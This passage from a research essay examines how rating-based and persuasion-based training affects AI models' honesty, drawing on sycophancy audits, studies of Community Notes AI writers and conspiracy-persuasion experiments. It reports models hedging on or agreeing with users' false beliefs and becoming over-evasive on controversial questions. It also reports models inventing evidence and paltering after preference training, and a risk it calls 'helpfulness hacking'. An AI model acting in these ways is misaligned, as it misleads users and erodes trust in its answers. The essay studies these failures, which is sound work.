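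We can't tell from these audits whether ratings caused the change. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had updated their chatbots to decline less often and given them access to the web, where false news stories were circulating. Either could have contributed, and the audited claims differ from month to month. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the leading chatbots still repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

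Outright refusal is the easiest kind of avoidance to count. Hedging is harder to count because a hedged reply may technically contain a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven models respond when a user mentions a false statement while asking for something else. For example, a student preparing for an exam might ask for search terms on the topic, or a professor might ask for academic papers. Across five languages, the models pushed back in some way in 65.3% of replies and did not challenge the error in the remaining third or so.

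The models didn't recognise every error, but that only partly explains why they failed to push back. Most of them pushed back more often when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. Pushback also increased when the researchers made the reply begin with "Wait a minute", although the models then objected to some true statements too.

Of the replies that pushed back, typically fewer than half said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest used phrases such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all replies, pushback was mixed with praise or confirmation, which usually came first.

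To learn whether readers noticed, the researchers asked 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese to rate false statements before and after reading such replies. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation, compared with 28.7% after a hedged one. The German figures were almost the same. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that mixed affirmation with hedging had a significant effect. Each of the 12 groups had only about 25 people, so that exception may be due to chance.

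Even the explicit refutations left more than half of the ratings uncorrected. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback, so some readers probably missed it. Many tests of sycophancy would count a hedged sentence in a long, helpful reply as a correction, but it had much the same effect on these English and German readers as saying nothing.

A reply can also correct a false assumption and then proceed as if it were true. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from an online medical forum in which a clinician had redirected the patient instead of answering the question as asked. In one example based on these questions, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe asks how to take out a splinter. She needs urgent medical care. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red,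 then explained how to do it.

Sambara and colleagues therefore score whether the reply addresses the false assumption separately from whether it still gives the advice that the assumption called for. They found that five recent models often did both. A scorer with only one label would have to mark the splinter reply as either a correction or an agreement, though the patient might act on either half.

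Some models rarely avoid taking a position. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) sorts replies to questions containing a false assumption into those that reject it, those that accept it and those that are imprecise. A GPT model rejected the assumption 84% of the time and accepted it 10% of the time, while a Mistral model rejected it 2% of the time and accepted it 92%. The remaining replies, about 6% for each model, were imprecise, so the models differed almost entirely in whether they corrected the assumption or agreed with it.

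### When less agreement means more avoidance

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tracked how models' answers to individual questions changed with the prompt. They gave three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches, which the models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". They asked each question neutrally, then with the user stating a belief, then with the same belief and an instruction not to agree with it unless it was true. The table shows two of the six settings, with the user stating the wrong answer.

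| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao, without reasoning | Question only | 44.3% | 12.5% | 43.2% |
| Doubao, without reasoning | With the wrong belief | 42.1% | 21.6% | 36.3% |
| Doubao, without reasoning | With the belief and the instruction | 37.8% | 12.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | Question only | 61.3% | 29.3% | 9.5% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | With the wrong belief | 56.1% | 41.4% | 2.5% |
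| Qwen, with reasoning | With the belief and the instruction | 63.3% | 33.5% | 3.2% |

The instruction cut Doubao's wrong answers from 21.6% to 12.3%, a good result by the two-valued measure. But Doubao also gave fewer correct answers, and it gave uncertain answers half the time. With Qwen, most of the drop in wrong answers was matched by a rise in correct ones.

When the user stated a false belief, these models gave fewer uncertain answers in five of the six settings, mostly because they moved from uncertainty to the user's wrong answer. The exception was DeepSeek without reasoning, whose overall rate of uncertain answers rose from 27.5% to 30.5%. Of the questions it had originally answered correctly, it switched to "uncertain" on 18.4% and to the wrong answer on 12.1%. Reluctance to contradict the user can explain only part of the overall increase in uncertain answers, because the rate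 also rose to 29.3% when the user stated the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues varied the prompts but not the models' training, so we can't tell from their results where any of these tendencies came from. We can't tell from the replies in *Pushback in a Haystack* and *MedRedFlag* either, because they come from finished models. A finished model's behaviour reflects the example answers it was trained on, its developer's instructions and other kinds of training, along with any human ratings.

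### Can ratings themselves teach avoidance?

The most direct account comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes an earlier Anthropic assistant that often refused to answer controversial questions and, after an objectionable request, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's researchers attributed this to their crowd-workers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests, but they did not base this explanation on a controlled comparison. If they were right, the evasiveness that raters rewarded for harmful requests spread to questions that only resembled them. A user who asks about vaccines and autism might then get an evasive answer that no rater would have chosen for that question.

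Training on ratings can also reduce avoidance. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained two versions of a model directly on users' choices from Chatbot Arena and compared each with its own earlier checkpoint. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 9.1 percentage points in one version and by 6.8 in the other, which had seen safety material late in its initial training. Arena users probably dislike having their own questions refused, whereas Anthropic's crowd-workers were judging replies to harmful requests. A before-and-after comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of ratings than an audit does. But this kind of training might weaken refusals somewhat whatever the raters chose, and refusing to help with something dangerous is different from avoiding a user's misconception.

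In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted an assistant's uncertain answers in a simulated shop before and after preference training. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, and the assistant can see whether the cheapest option has it. The table shows how the answers of one small model, Llama-3-8b, changed.

| What the product data showed | Said it had the feature | Expressed uncertainty | Said it lacked the feature |
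| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |

Training replaced both the unwelcome truth and the non-committal answer with a welcome falsehood. In the example with evasion, the middling reply also became less likely once β was high enough. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model represented as true. After training, its answers to customers were less closely tied to those estimates, though the model had not lost the facts.

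Other kinds of evasion increased. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, became 57.8% more frequent, and vague qualifiers became 26.8% more frequent, as judged by a language model. Paltering also became more harmful to customers. The loss associated with it grew from 0.49 to 0.89, on a scale where buying an unsuitable product counts as −1 and buying the cheapest suitable one counts as 1. The frequencies are less certain, because people who judged a sample of the replies hardly agreed with one another about which ones contained these faults.

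All the ratings in this experiment came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *RLHS*). The model played the customer and chose between two conversations before it found out how the purchase had turned out. The customer also had a hope, for example about a television, rather than a belief about the world. So the experiment shows what training on immediate satisfaction can do to honest uncertainty, but not how a model trained on human ratings would respond to a misconception.

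None of these studies included the experiment needed to answer this question. Researchers would have to train copies of one model on human ratings that differ only in how the raters treated evasive replies to false beliefs, and count explanations, bare denials, agreement and avoidance separately before and after training.

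## What happened when models began writing fact-checks for raters who disagree?

Since September 2025, the social network X has rewarded language models for writing corrections that people find helpful. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with sources, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone who sees the post only if its ratings give it a high enough score. Humans wrote all the notes from the launch in January 2021 until X admitted the first AI writer, and they still do all the rating.

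According to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the American think tank R Street Institute, AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading. A model therefore gains nothing by agreeing with a false post. It can explain the error, deny the claim with little explanation or leave the post alone, so Community Notes is a good place to look for avoidance.

### A score that discounts one-sided approval

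A team at Twitter, as X was then called, designed the scoring algorithm and described it in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). The current version counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

- μ is raters' general tendency to find notes helpful.
- i_u is how lenient this rater is.
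- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, expressed as positive or negative numbers. Their product raises the prediction if both are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the helpfulness that neither leniency nor a shared viewpoint explains. This is the note's score.

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, with no information about anyone's politics, but the viewpoints it finds correspond closely to left and right. To appear under a post, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*).

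In this invented example, μ is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient (so i_u is 0), and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Each note has 1,000 ratings.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Overall approval | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 90% | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
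| C | No ratings | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |

Notes A and B have the same overall approval, but viewpoint explains most of B's approval. With the values in the table, the formula predicts that B's rating will be 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 from raters on the right and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 from raters on the left, which matches their ratings exactly.

An i_n of 0.6 and an f_n of 0 would fit Note C's ratings equally well. But the algorithm penalises large values, and does so five times as heavily for i_n as for f_n. It therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint unless people with other viewpoints also approve.

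The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. In the example, a note that everyone on both sides found helpful would need 18 ratings to reach 0.40, while on X the practical minimum is about ten. Laprevotte examined nearly 530,000 undecided notes that met all the other main conditions, and about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. X shows only about 9% of all notes.

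This system protects against partisan errors better than against errors that both sides share. If people on the left and right both believe that an earthworm cut in half becomes two worms, they may all rate the correction unhelpful. The algorithm would then give the correction a low i_n and an f_n near zero, as it would a bad note. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may find a misleading note helpful because it fits what they already believe. Requiring agreement across viewpoints helps only if raters with some of those viewpoints reject the error, so counterintuitive truths are particularly hard cases.

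### Turning the ratings into a reward

In 2025, researchers including members of X's Community Notes team proposed training models on these ratings, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback (Li, De and colleagues, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*). A preference model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note and use these predictions to calculate its expected i_n, which would be the language model's reward. A note that appealed to only one side would receive little reward, whereas ordinary preference training may end up rewarding whatever appeals to a fairly uniform group of raters.

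Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained this way becomes very good at writing persuasive but inaccurate notes. If helpfulness and accuracy don't match perfectly, polished but misleading notes could pass more easily, and better models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. The researchers also expect simple training on the predicted score to produce bland notes in an "optimally inoffensive" style, and they suggest rewarding notes that take a new approach as well.

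The first warning matters because raters don't measure accuracy directly. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to check health notes that raters had found helpful. Only 73% cited relevant sources, represented them correctly and helped the reader. These are a model's judgements, and a note can misrepresent its source and still be true. An earlier study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found that 97% were entirely accurate, but those notes were written before AI writers were introduced, when nobody was training a model to maximise the score.

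Ratings don't measure belief change, so Wojcik and colleagues tested it separately. In April 2022 they showed Twitter users potentially misleading posts with or without a note. Notes that the algorithm scored highly made people about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim.

In an earlier survey, notes chosen by a simple supermajority of raters reduced agreement by 22%, the same as the average for all the notes tested. Notes chosen by the new type of algorithm reduced it by 41%. Approval from people who usually disagree may be a better guide to belief change than approval alone. However, the survey included only 38 notes, and the team used its results to choose the algorithm, so the 41% is probably too high. Both surveys measured beliefs only once, so they don't show whether the effect lasted. A later review, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social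 Media* (2025), still found too little data to say how well notes counter misinformation.

### An AI writer in the field

The first field test of AI notes used a model that hadn't been trained on these ratings. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), two researchers at MIT built a system that used one of xAI's Grok models to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write notes. It published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

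Raters in the political centre rated the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, and faster on the right. By the fitted curve, it was still 10 points at −0.5 on the viewpoint scale (left of centre), but about 1 point at +0.5. It had almost disappeared by −1, and raters at +1 would have preferred the human notes. When Li and Bakker instead sorted raters into three groups, the advantage was 9.5 points on the left, 9.8 in the centre and 1.2 on the right.

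X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human notes (18%). Human volunteers could write about a post as soon as they saw it, while X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and notes with few ratings score lower.

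To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18), but the difference in how many notes would have been shown was not statistically significant. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%. The advantage seems real, but it is much smaller than the ten-point gap suggests when the same people judge both notes.

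R Street Institute found the opposite pattern in display rates. From September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of all AI notes and 8.9% of all human notes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the field test, because the human notes in R Street's data could be on any post, including many that hardly anyone saw or wanted corrected.

Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They ticked "good sources" more often for Li and Bakker's AI notes than for human ones, and "argumentative or biased" less often. Among ratings that could include a criticism, they ticked "incorrect" about equally often, in 24.0% of ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes. The AI notes therefore seem to have been rated better because of their sourcing and tone, not because raters noticed fewer errors in them.

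The AI notes were also longer and harder to read, at about a tenth-grade reading level versus seventh-grade for the human notes. But easier notes may do more to slow a post's spread. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), notes at a fifth-grade level or below reduced further reposts by 47%, and those above a tenth-grade level by 39%. The study didn't randomly assign reading levels, but its results suggest that the notes raters prefer may not be the ones that reduce reposts most.

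The AI writer's clearest weakness was correcting posts that didn't need it. Raters ticked "note not needed" in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer often treated jokes or opinions as factual claims. R Street describes an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only joking about it.

### How the Community Writer selects posts

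The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, run by SpaceXAI, the company that now operates Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the two writing models that the Community Writer used in June 2026. One was Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, had extra training using "inputs about what people previously found helpful". The paper describes this training only in general terms, so we can't tell how closely it follows the 2025 proposal.

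Before either model writes anything, a separate program called the Notable Post Model predicts whether a post will earn a helpful note. It uses the post's text and other information, such as views, reposts and the author's history with Community Notes. The table shows what happened to posts in the largest feed, which includes posts that only one user may have questioned, for example by asking Grok "is this true?"

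| Stage | Posts remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 |
| The Notable Post Model expects a helpful note | 116,649 |
| A writing model drafts a note | 76,787 |
| At least one draft passes the filters | 8,981 |
| Raters find a note helpful | 946 |

The Notable Post Model passed 17.1% of the posts. The writing models may then produce no note if they classify a post as needing no correction or can't find good enough sources. Each model can write up to three drafts, and a program trained on past ratings picks the best one, which is a small version of best-of-N. Other filters check the sources and predict whether raters will find the note helpful. These filters are stricter when fewer users have asked for a note.

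Selection continues after publication, when a Deletion Model checks the ratings every minute and removes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

X gives every AI writer a reason to be selective about which posts to correct, because the number of notes it can publish each day depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total, excluding some notes with too few ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can generally publish 50 notes a day, while one with 20% can publish 500. Correcting a false post can therefore reduce how many other posts the writer may correct if raters ignore or dislike the note.

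By the programme's own measures, the Community Writer did well. It wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while its notes received only 22% of all ratings. That share is low partly because deleted notes stop collecting ratings. Its selection now affects much of what X's users see. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

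### Saving raters' time or avoiding unpopular corrections?

The Notable Post Model misses some posts that people corrected successfully. Of all the posts with a helpful human note, 73.4% appeared in the largest feed, but only 55.8% remained after the model filtered it. The model discarded 83% of the feed, including about a quarter of the posts with helpful notes. Discarding 83% at random would have reduced coverage to about 13%, so the model is good at finding posts where a note can succeed.

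This may be a sensible way to use volunteers' time. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had little chance of appearing. A correction that X never shows doesn't help the post's readers, and skipping a post that few people see does little harm. Many of the discarded posts were probably true, or jokes. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. X had shown notes on 7.0% of those that Grok labeled false and 1.6% of those it labeled true. If those labels were mostly right, a higher chance of earning a helpful note is at least partly a sign that a post is false.

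But the Notable Post Model predicts whether a note on a post will succeed with raters, not whether the post is false. The 2025 proposal had blurred this distinction by describing "content likely to be misleading" as posts on which a note could well be rated helpful. A false claim doesn't meet that description if raters don't want to evaluate the correction.

*The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) offers evidence that raters neglect some corrections. The researchers collected about 2,250 vaccine posts that had Community Notes, and asked 382 people how plausible the claims were and how hard they would be to fact-check. Claims that seemed harder to check were less likely to have a helpful note. Wack and colleagues think volunteers avoid the effort of evaluating such notes. The data are observational, and the notes on difficult claims may also have been worse. Either way, a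 model trained on such outcomes could learn to pass over plausible falsehoods, the ones most likely to deceive people.

Human volunteers are selective too. *Request a Note* (2025) found that only 53.6% of posts where users requested a note had received one, and that the odds were 28.6% lower for political posts. A model that avoids some posts might therefore be no more selective than the people it learned from, but it applies the same preferences to hundreds of thousands of posts a month.

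The fall in coverage from 73.4% to 55.8% can't settle the question, because coverage is measured only on posts where a human note succeeded. If the model discards a false post whose correction raters would have ignored, coverage doesn't fall. The model's choices may also affect its later training, because a post that the Community Writer skips and nobody else corrects counts as one without a helpful note. The next version could then be trained to skip similar posts.

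X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, cover some of the posts that other note writers don't. Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes in their own words, and Grok decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. The notes' scores generally improved with revision, especially after Grok adopted a suggestion that challenged the main claim. These scores measure raters' approval, and the study didn't test whether the notes became more accurate.

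Of the posts with collaborative notes, 76.5% had no other proposed note. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The typical collaborative note had five raters, too few for it to reach that status. This fits the view that raters' time is the main constraint, but it doesn't explain why so few people rated these notes. The posts may have been unimportant, or the corrections may have been hard to judge. Some volunteers also objected to AI writing notes at all.

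To distinguish between the two readings, independent fact-checkers would need to judge a random sample of the posts discarded at each stage, without seeing any ratings. Researchers would also need to know how many people saw each post and how plausible its claim seemed. If the Notable Post Model passed plausible and implausible falsehoods equally often when their audiences were similar, it would probably just be saving raters' time. If it discarded more of the plausible ones, it would be filtering out posts that are difficult to correct, even if nobody had intended that. SpaceXAI has published the model's training code, which should make this easier for outsiders to test.

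SpaceXAI could also let a random sample of discarded posts through, publish accurate notes on them and ask enough volunteers to rate each note. The ratings would show whether the corrections had lacked only attention or whether raters didn't want them.

Neither test would show whether training on ratings changed the writing model itself. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same instructions and false posts to CN Grok and to the same model before its extra training, then count how often each declined to write a note. Comparing CN Grok with Grok 4.20 as the Community Writer uses them wouldn't be enough, because their instructions differ.

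## Does rewarding persuasion favour true explanations over false ones?

On Community Notes, AI writers can publish only corrections. Suppose a developer instead rewarded a chatbot for changing people's minds, whatever it argued for. The chatbot would learn to explain the truth if true explanations are easier to make convincing, but if false ones work just as well, it would get better at arguing for any conclusion.

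### Why truth might have an edge, and why it might not

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) set out both possibilities before testing them. Persuasion might favour the truth because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and strong arguments persuade people more easily than weak ones. Language models can now produce arguments for any claim with almost no effort, so the quality of the arguments might decide which side is more persuasive.

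On the other hand, listeners respond to what looks like evidence. A speaker who is free to invent facts can say everything an honest speaker can, and much more. If listeners can't tell which facts are invented, being honest only reduces the number of persuasive things a speaker can say.

Whether rewarding persuasion favours true explanations therefore depends heavily on how often listeners notice that an explanation is wrong. In this invented example, a listener thinks an unfamiliar claim is equally likely to be true or false. A model can produce a convincing case for either side, and she never finds a flaw in a true case. She hears a case for the claim and finds no flaw in it.

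| Chance that she would notice a flaw in a false case | How likely she should now think the claim is |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

In the first row, she should not change her mind at all, because she would have heard an equally good case if the claim were false. If people who can't check an argument change their minds anyway, rewarding persuasion does not train a model to favour true explanations over false ones.

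### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Unlike the committed believers in the original conspiracy dialogues, these participants chose a theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

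The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Average belief started at about 55. It rose 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell 12.1 points when the model debunked it, and the sizes of these shifts did not differ significantly.

The table shows the results for several models. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence whichever side it argued, except in the third row. The last column gives the share of the model's supporting claims that scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy in an automated fact-check.

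| Model | Belief after promotion | Belief after debunking | False claims when promoting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

There was more real evidence for debunking theories than for promoting them. Only 4.5% of standard GPT-4o's claims were false when it debunked a theory, although it was allowed to lie. When it promoted a theory, it invented evidence to fill the gap, and people's beliefs shifted about as much as they did after a debunking.

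Debunking did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model debunked their theory, compared with 7% when it promoted it. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs. The scale may explain part of the difference, because the average participant started slightly above the middle and had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

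The false beliefs were also easy to reverse, at least immediately. After the conversation promoting a false belief, participants read that the AI had probably misled them, then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its original level. This is a best case for correction, because the second model had the full transcript and the first model's instructions. Outside an experiment, people who have been misled rarely get such a quick and complete rebuttal.

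Telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced the effect of promoting a theory by nearly two-thirds, while debunking worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model didn't argue for it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as the same model without the restriction. Truth's clear advantage here came from the rule imposed on the model, not from listeners' ability to spot falsehoods.

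The rule didn't remove the problem, because a model can mislead people with facts. Belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's promoting conversations that had the most accurate claims. A chatbot could correctly tell someone who believes that an earthworm cut in half becomes two worms that both halves keep moving and that some worms regrow lost segments, without mentioning that the tail will die.

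When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2, a recent model, argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average.

For preference training, it matters whether people also liked the misleading conversations. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting model's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 and the debunking model's at 3.84. They also found the promoting model more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. A preference model trained on such ratings would favour promotion. However, debunking received higher ratings in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, and the main text doesn't explain the discrepancy. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than the changes in belief.

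Debunking had a larger effect than promotion on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after debunking. It rose by less than 9 points after promotion by Claude or Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about false claims when their reputation is at stake, but a rater choosing between two responses in private has no such reason for caution.

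### Listeners who have something to check against

Conspiracy theories are a poor test of whether truth itself persuades, because the true and false sides differ in many other ways, such as how familiar or exciting they are. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, each with two possible answers. People did no better than chance on them overall. After answering, participants discussed five of the questions with an advisor instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

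The table shows how often people adopted the advisor's answer when it contradicted their own.

| Conversation | Advisor argued for the right answer | Advisor argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, on a question people were unsure about | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5, first conversation, on a question people felt sure about | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-5, on a question people felt sure about | 78% | 63% |
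| Another participant, on a question people felt sure about | 65% | 33% |

True explanations had an advantage over false ones only when people felt sure of their answers, though for GPT-5 the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure have little knowledge to help them detect a falsehood. Someone who is confident and right often has a reason for her answer and can compare the model's argument with it. This fits the research on listeners who can check an argument for themselves.

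In another experiment, some participants saw only a message naming the answer the AI recommended. They adopted it 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, so the right answers were not simply more plausible. In conversations on similar questions, the figures were 81% and 48%, so discussing the reasons may have helped people recognise the right answer. But the gap between right and wrong answers was small in people's first conversation and grew in later ones, which makes it harder to interpret.

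Human advisors did particularly badly when they had to argue for a false answer they believed to be false, persuading people only 26% of the time. GPT-5 persuaded people of false answers 63% of the time, which suggests that a model is less hampered by arguing for something untrue. However, the advantage of arguing for the true answer did not differ significantly between human and AI advisors.

People also failed to learn from experience which models to distrust when they didn't find out the correct answers. In one experiment, they had four conversations with a model that was always right or always wrong. In the fifth conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 90% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 89%. When people did learn the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 95% and 61%. Raters who compare responses on unfamiliar subjects usually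 don't learn the correct answers either.

### When a fact-checking system is wrong

A model that hasn't been told to deceive may still argue for something false because it is mistaken. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, built a fact-checking system in which copies of GPT-4o debate a claim using evidence from Wikipedia, while other copies act as judges. It gave the right verdict on about 78% of 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking site Snopes had already investigated.

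The researchers then asked 200 people to judge claims as true or false. Some saw no explanation, some saw the system's, some saw the one from Snopes, and some saw both. All knew that explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The table shows their accuracy on false claims.

| What people saw | Claims the system judged correctly | Claims the system judged wrongly |
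| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 63.6% | 59.6% |
| The system's explanation | 80.4% | 42.0% |
| Snopes' explanation | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Both explanations | 88.0% | 68.0% |

The system's correct explanations raised readers' accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and its mistaken ones lowered it by about 18. The mistaken explanations therefore influenced these readers about as strongly as the correct ones.

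A correct explanation helped less when it appeared beside the mistaken one. On the claims that the system judged wrongly, the Snopes explanation alone raised accuracy by 21.6 points. Adding the system's mistaken explanation reduced that gain by 13.2 points.

Such a system can still do more good than harm if it is usually right. The system judged 203 of the 252 false claims correctly. If its explanations had the same effect on all 252 as in the experiment, they would raise readers' accuracy on false claims by about 10 points on average. A similar calculation for true claims gives about 6 points. These estimates are rough because each condition had only 25 people, and different people judged the claims the system got right and the claims it got wrong. The benefit comes from the system's accuracy, and readers' responses would not push it to become more accurate.

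### Choosing replies for their persuasiveness

None of these models had been trained to persuade the people who talked to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what such training adds. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about political issues such as immigration or housing. The researchers measured how far the conversations moved people's opinions and used another model to check 466,769 of the models' claims.

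The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their replies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Other approaches, such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values, did less well. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

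The claims only had to sound factual, whether or not they were true. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a preference model to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most. At each turn, the system sampled at least 12 replies and used the one this model scored highest (best-of-N sampling). For the open models, which the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did not make them more persuasive.

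The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind contained an average of 22.1 factual claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, across all conditions. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 15 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about 5 and 1, so people had many more claims to check.

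The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the reason the claims persuade. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show whether more fabrication would have helped. The experiments also concern opinions, most of which are neither true nor false, so they can't show whether people are easier to move toward a true conclusion than a false one.

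Rewarding persuasion doesn't remove falsehoods, even if they don't make explanations more persuasive. A developer who wants accurate explanations would have to reward accuracy separately.

### Training directly on changes of belief

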